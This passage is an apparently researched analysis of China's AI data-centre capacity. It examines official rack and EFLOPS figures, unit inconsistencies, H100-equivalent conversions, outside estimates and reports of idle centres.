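Qingyang, in Gansu, started later than the other hubs and has grown the fastest, according to CCTV News' *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). It has over 110,000 standard racks in operation and 306,000 PFLOPS of computing power, nearly all for AI. These figures are hard to reconcile. The racks are rated at 275 megawatts in total, which would mean 1.1 PFLOPS per kilowatt. An eight-chip H100 server delivers about 0.8, and Epoch AI's estimates for the Huawei site imply less than 0.5. Nvidia's newer chips could reach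 Qingyang's ratio, but the United States has restricted their sale to China. Perhaps some operators reported their chips' 8-bit ratings, which are typically twice their 16-bit ratings, or the computing total includes machines outside the racks that CCTV News counted.

So far the program has concentrated computing in the hubs more clearly than it has shifted computing west. A government data institute put the hubs' share of national AI computing at nearly 90% in June 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. But three of the hubs are in the east, which still had 55.9% that month, compared with 32.6% for the west, 10.6% for central China and 0.9% for the northeast, according to industry ministry figures in ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026).

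### How the ministry counts

The industry ministry's totals depend at least partly on forms that operators fill in themselves. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) is one city's notice for the national survey. The commission told companies to register every site with more than 100 standard racks in an online system within a week. The notice doesn't mention inspections.

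The ministry is now adding automatic monitoring. ITHome reports that in July 2026 Gao Wen, head of the Peng Cheng Laboratory, said 70% of the country's computing resources were in a database that updates in real time. This should make the figures more reliable, but better coverage can also raise the reported total even if no one installs new chips.

The most widely repeated totals, 10.85 million standard racks and 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in June 2025, come from a vice minister's speech that August, reported in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). The ministry's figure for the end of September 2026 is 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146% in a year, according to Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). The newest rack count, for June, is from CCTV News. The table also includes figures for June 2024 from Liu's *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (2024), and for the end of 2025 from the National Data Administration,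 a separate agency, as reported in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). It converts racks to power at 2.5 kilowatts each, and computing to H100 equivalents at that chip's 16-bit rating.

| Date | Standard racks | Rated power | AI computing | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 8.3 million | 20.8 GW | 76 EFLOPS | not comparable |
| June 2025 | 10.85 million | 27.1 GW | 788 EFLOPS | 0.80 million |
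| December 2025 | 13.73 million | 34.3 GW | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.61 million |
| June 2026 | 15.56 million | 38.9 GW | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | – | – | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.62 million |

Reported AI computing rose from 76 EFLOPS in June 2024 to 788 in June 2025, but most of that tenfold increase is almost certainly due to a change of number format. The 76 EFLOPS was part of a national total of 246. By the end of 2024 that total had reached 280 EFLOPS, which the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels as 32-bit. CAICT labels the 788 as 16-bit. If both figures used the same format, AI computing in mid-2025 would have been almost three times as large as all computing six months earlier. China's 2025 target of about 105 EFLOPS for AI fits the older series, so comparing it with the 788 would wrongly suggest that China beat the target more than sevenfold.

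Growth since June 2025 is easier to believe. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026) reports a rise of 177% in the year to June 2026, or about 1,400 EFLOPS, which matches the figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. CAICT, citing International Data Corporation, says China's market for AI accelerators was over 2.7 million cards in 2024. If companies installed the same number in the year to June 2026, the cards would need to average a little over half the computing power of an H100. That is a high average for a market that includes many weaker chips, but sales have probably grown since 2024, which would lower it.

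The agency that reported the 90% hub share also reported a national total of 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for June 2026, about 10% above the ministry's figure. The difference is larger than Hohhot's entire capacity.

### Why the totals overstate usable AI capacity

Ordinary servers probably take up most of the 38.9 gigawatts. At the Huawei site's estimated 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, the country's AI chips would need about 4.6 gigawatts, or 12% of the rated power. The real share may be considerably higher, because weaker chips use more electricity for the same computing. Even twice that share would leave about three quarters of the rated power for other work.

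Racks also draw less power on average than they are rated for. According to CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024), the 8.1 million racks in operation at the end of 2023 used 150 billion kilowatt-hours that year, or 1.6% of China's electricity, which makes the conference's claim of 3% in 2021 look even less likely. That consumption averages 17 gigawatts, against a rated 20. If it includes cooling and other overheads, and these added 42% to the machines' own use, the national average for mid-2025, the machines drew about 12 gigawatts, or 60% of the rated power.

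That is close to KZ Consulting's estimate that 56% of racks held equipment in 2023. The comparison is a useful but rough check on the series, since filled racks seldom run at full power. The agreement is weaker evidence if CAICT estimated the electricity from rack numbers instead of using meter readings.

The H100 conversion doesn't account for differences in how far chips fall short of their rated speed. CAICT's survey of industry practice found that reaching 40–50% of a cluster's rated speed when training a model counts as good. H100s also run below their rating, but Chinese chips may lose more, especially if their software is less mature.

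It also adds up chips that can't easily work together. CAICT says that training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips, while a center with a few hundred PFLOPS can adapt smaller models or run finished ones. By June 2026 China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). Even these may have less computing power than their card counts suggest. CAICT describes China Mobile's Harbin cluster as a 10,000-card center but puts its capacity at 6.93 EFLOPS, equal to about 7,000 H100s.

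Networks can combine the computing power of some separate data centers. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometers apart and got over 95% of the performance of a single cluster. At the end of 2025, though, the national platform could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7% of the country's AI computing. Companies can still use the rest directly, but nobody can simply assign all 2.6 million H100 equivalents to one task.

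### Estimates from outside China

In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of computing performance and China had 15% as of March 2025. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the estimate of China's share could be far off if Chinese owners disclose less than American ones.

Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases* leads to a similar number. At the end of 2024, the United States had 54% of the world's hyperscale capacity (the very large data centers of the biggest cloud and internet companies), measured in megawatts. China had about a third of the rest, or 15% of the world total. The match is partly coincidence, because Synergy counts all hyperscale data centers, not just those for AI.

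The gap in spending is wider. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspent China's four largest by roughly eight to one on AI infrastructure, and reached a similar result itself. It suggests that Chinese technology companies may spend less because they also rely on state-backed data centers. If so, company budgets understate China's capacity. These figures are consistent with the official claim that China ranks second in the world, since a country with 15% can be second when the leader has 75%.

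### Who counted the 500 projects

Many English-language readers first heard about China's idle AI data centers from a March 2025 MIT Technology Review article based on interviews with people in the industry. It reported that companies and governments had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, that at least 150 were finished by the end of 2024, and that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused.

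Neither project count is independent of China IDC Circle. The count of 500 comes from KZ Consulting, and the count of 150 comes from the association committee that hosts the China IDC industry conference. The article is therefore not a fully independent check on the portal's account of the buildout, because it relies partly on data from the portal's owner.

The 500 figure has also changed meaning between sources. Xiong gave it as the number of centers in operation or under construction and took it as a sign of demand. MIT Technology Review reported it as the number of projects announced, to show the scale of a glut.

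Liu reports that a separate count by China Telecom's research institute found over 250 intelligent computing centers built or under construction by June 2024, half of KZ Consulting's total for six months later. New construction could explain some of the difference, but doubling in six months would be fast, so the two counts probably use different definitions. China Telecom builds such centers itself and has its own interest in the subject.

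### What "unused" means

MIT Technology Review took the 80% figure from Chinese news outlets. It doesn't seem to come from a published survey, and "unused" could mean empty racks, chips nobody has rented, or rented chips that are idle. New data centers are also normally emptier than old ones, so the figure may be right for a group of new sites but wrong for the whole country.

The interviews are better evidence of why sites were empty. Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, describes a short construction boom just before the Chinese AI company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its free models in January 2025. Many investors had expected to rent chips to companies training their own models, but a good free model gave those companies a reason to stop training.

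A 2024 Chinese plan on energy-efficient data centers set a target for rack utilization (上架率) to reach at least 60% by the end of 2025. China would have met it if every data center were open but only 60% full. Sixth Tone reports the target as a goal of getting at least 60% of data centers "online", which suggests that up to 40% of the buildings might be switched off.

CAICT's November 2025 report carries more weight than most of the news coverage because CAICT belongs to the ministry that promoted these centers. The report found that workloads varied widely and that centers led by local state-owned companies had the most room for improvement, but it gives no averages by type of owner. It also criticizes a tendency to put construction ahead of operation.

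Use varied widely among the report's examples. A center in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, was over 80% full within three months of opening. In Wuxi, near Shanghai, a city platform pooled 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 computing centers but had served only 17 companies, for about 24 million yuan in total, though the centers may have had other customers. The successes are probably not typical, since CAICT had picked Lichuan as a model case.

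### Signs of recovery in 2026

By June 2026 customers had filled 71.4% of the country's racks, according to the ministry. If this figure is comparable with KZ Consulting's 56% for 2023, filled standard racks grew from about 4.5 million to 11.1 million in two and a half years, an increase equal to almost 90% of the racks that operators added. This is strong evidence of a recovery, although operators were building so fast that the number of empty racks also rose, from about 3.6 million to 4.4 million.

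The figure covers all data centers and counts racks rather than chips, so it doesn't contradict Huxiu's report that intelligent computing centers use only about 30% of their computing power on average.

Demand for running AI models has grown. According to official figures cited in CAICT's 2026 report, models in China processed 100 billion tokens (short pieces of words) a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026.

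DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two calculations. At that rate, processing 140 trillion tokens a day would take roughly 120 EFLOPS of actual computing. If chips reach 40% of their rated speed, this would occupy 300 EFLOPS of capacity, or 14% of the country's June total. At 10%, which is possible because chips running models often wait for memory, it would occupy 55%. Smaller models would lower these figures, while training and spare capacity for busy hours would raise them.

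Growth in token use may also help the smaller local centers, since they can run trained models even if they can't train large ones. But in April 2026, CAICT still described a mismatch between supply and demand. Computing capacity is scattered among many owners and regions, and moving a model from one manufacturer's chips to another's can require rewriting a lot of code. So a company that needs more capacity may be unable to use an idle center, even if the price is low.
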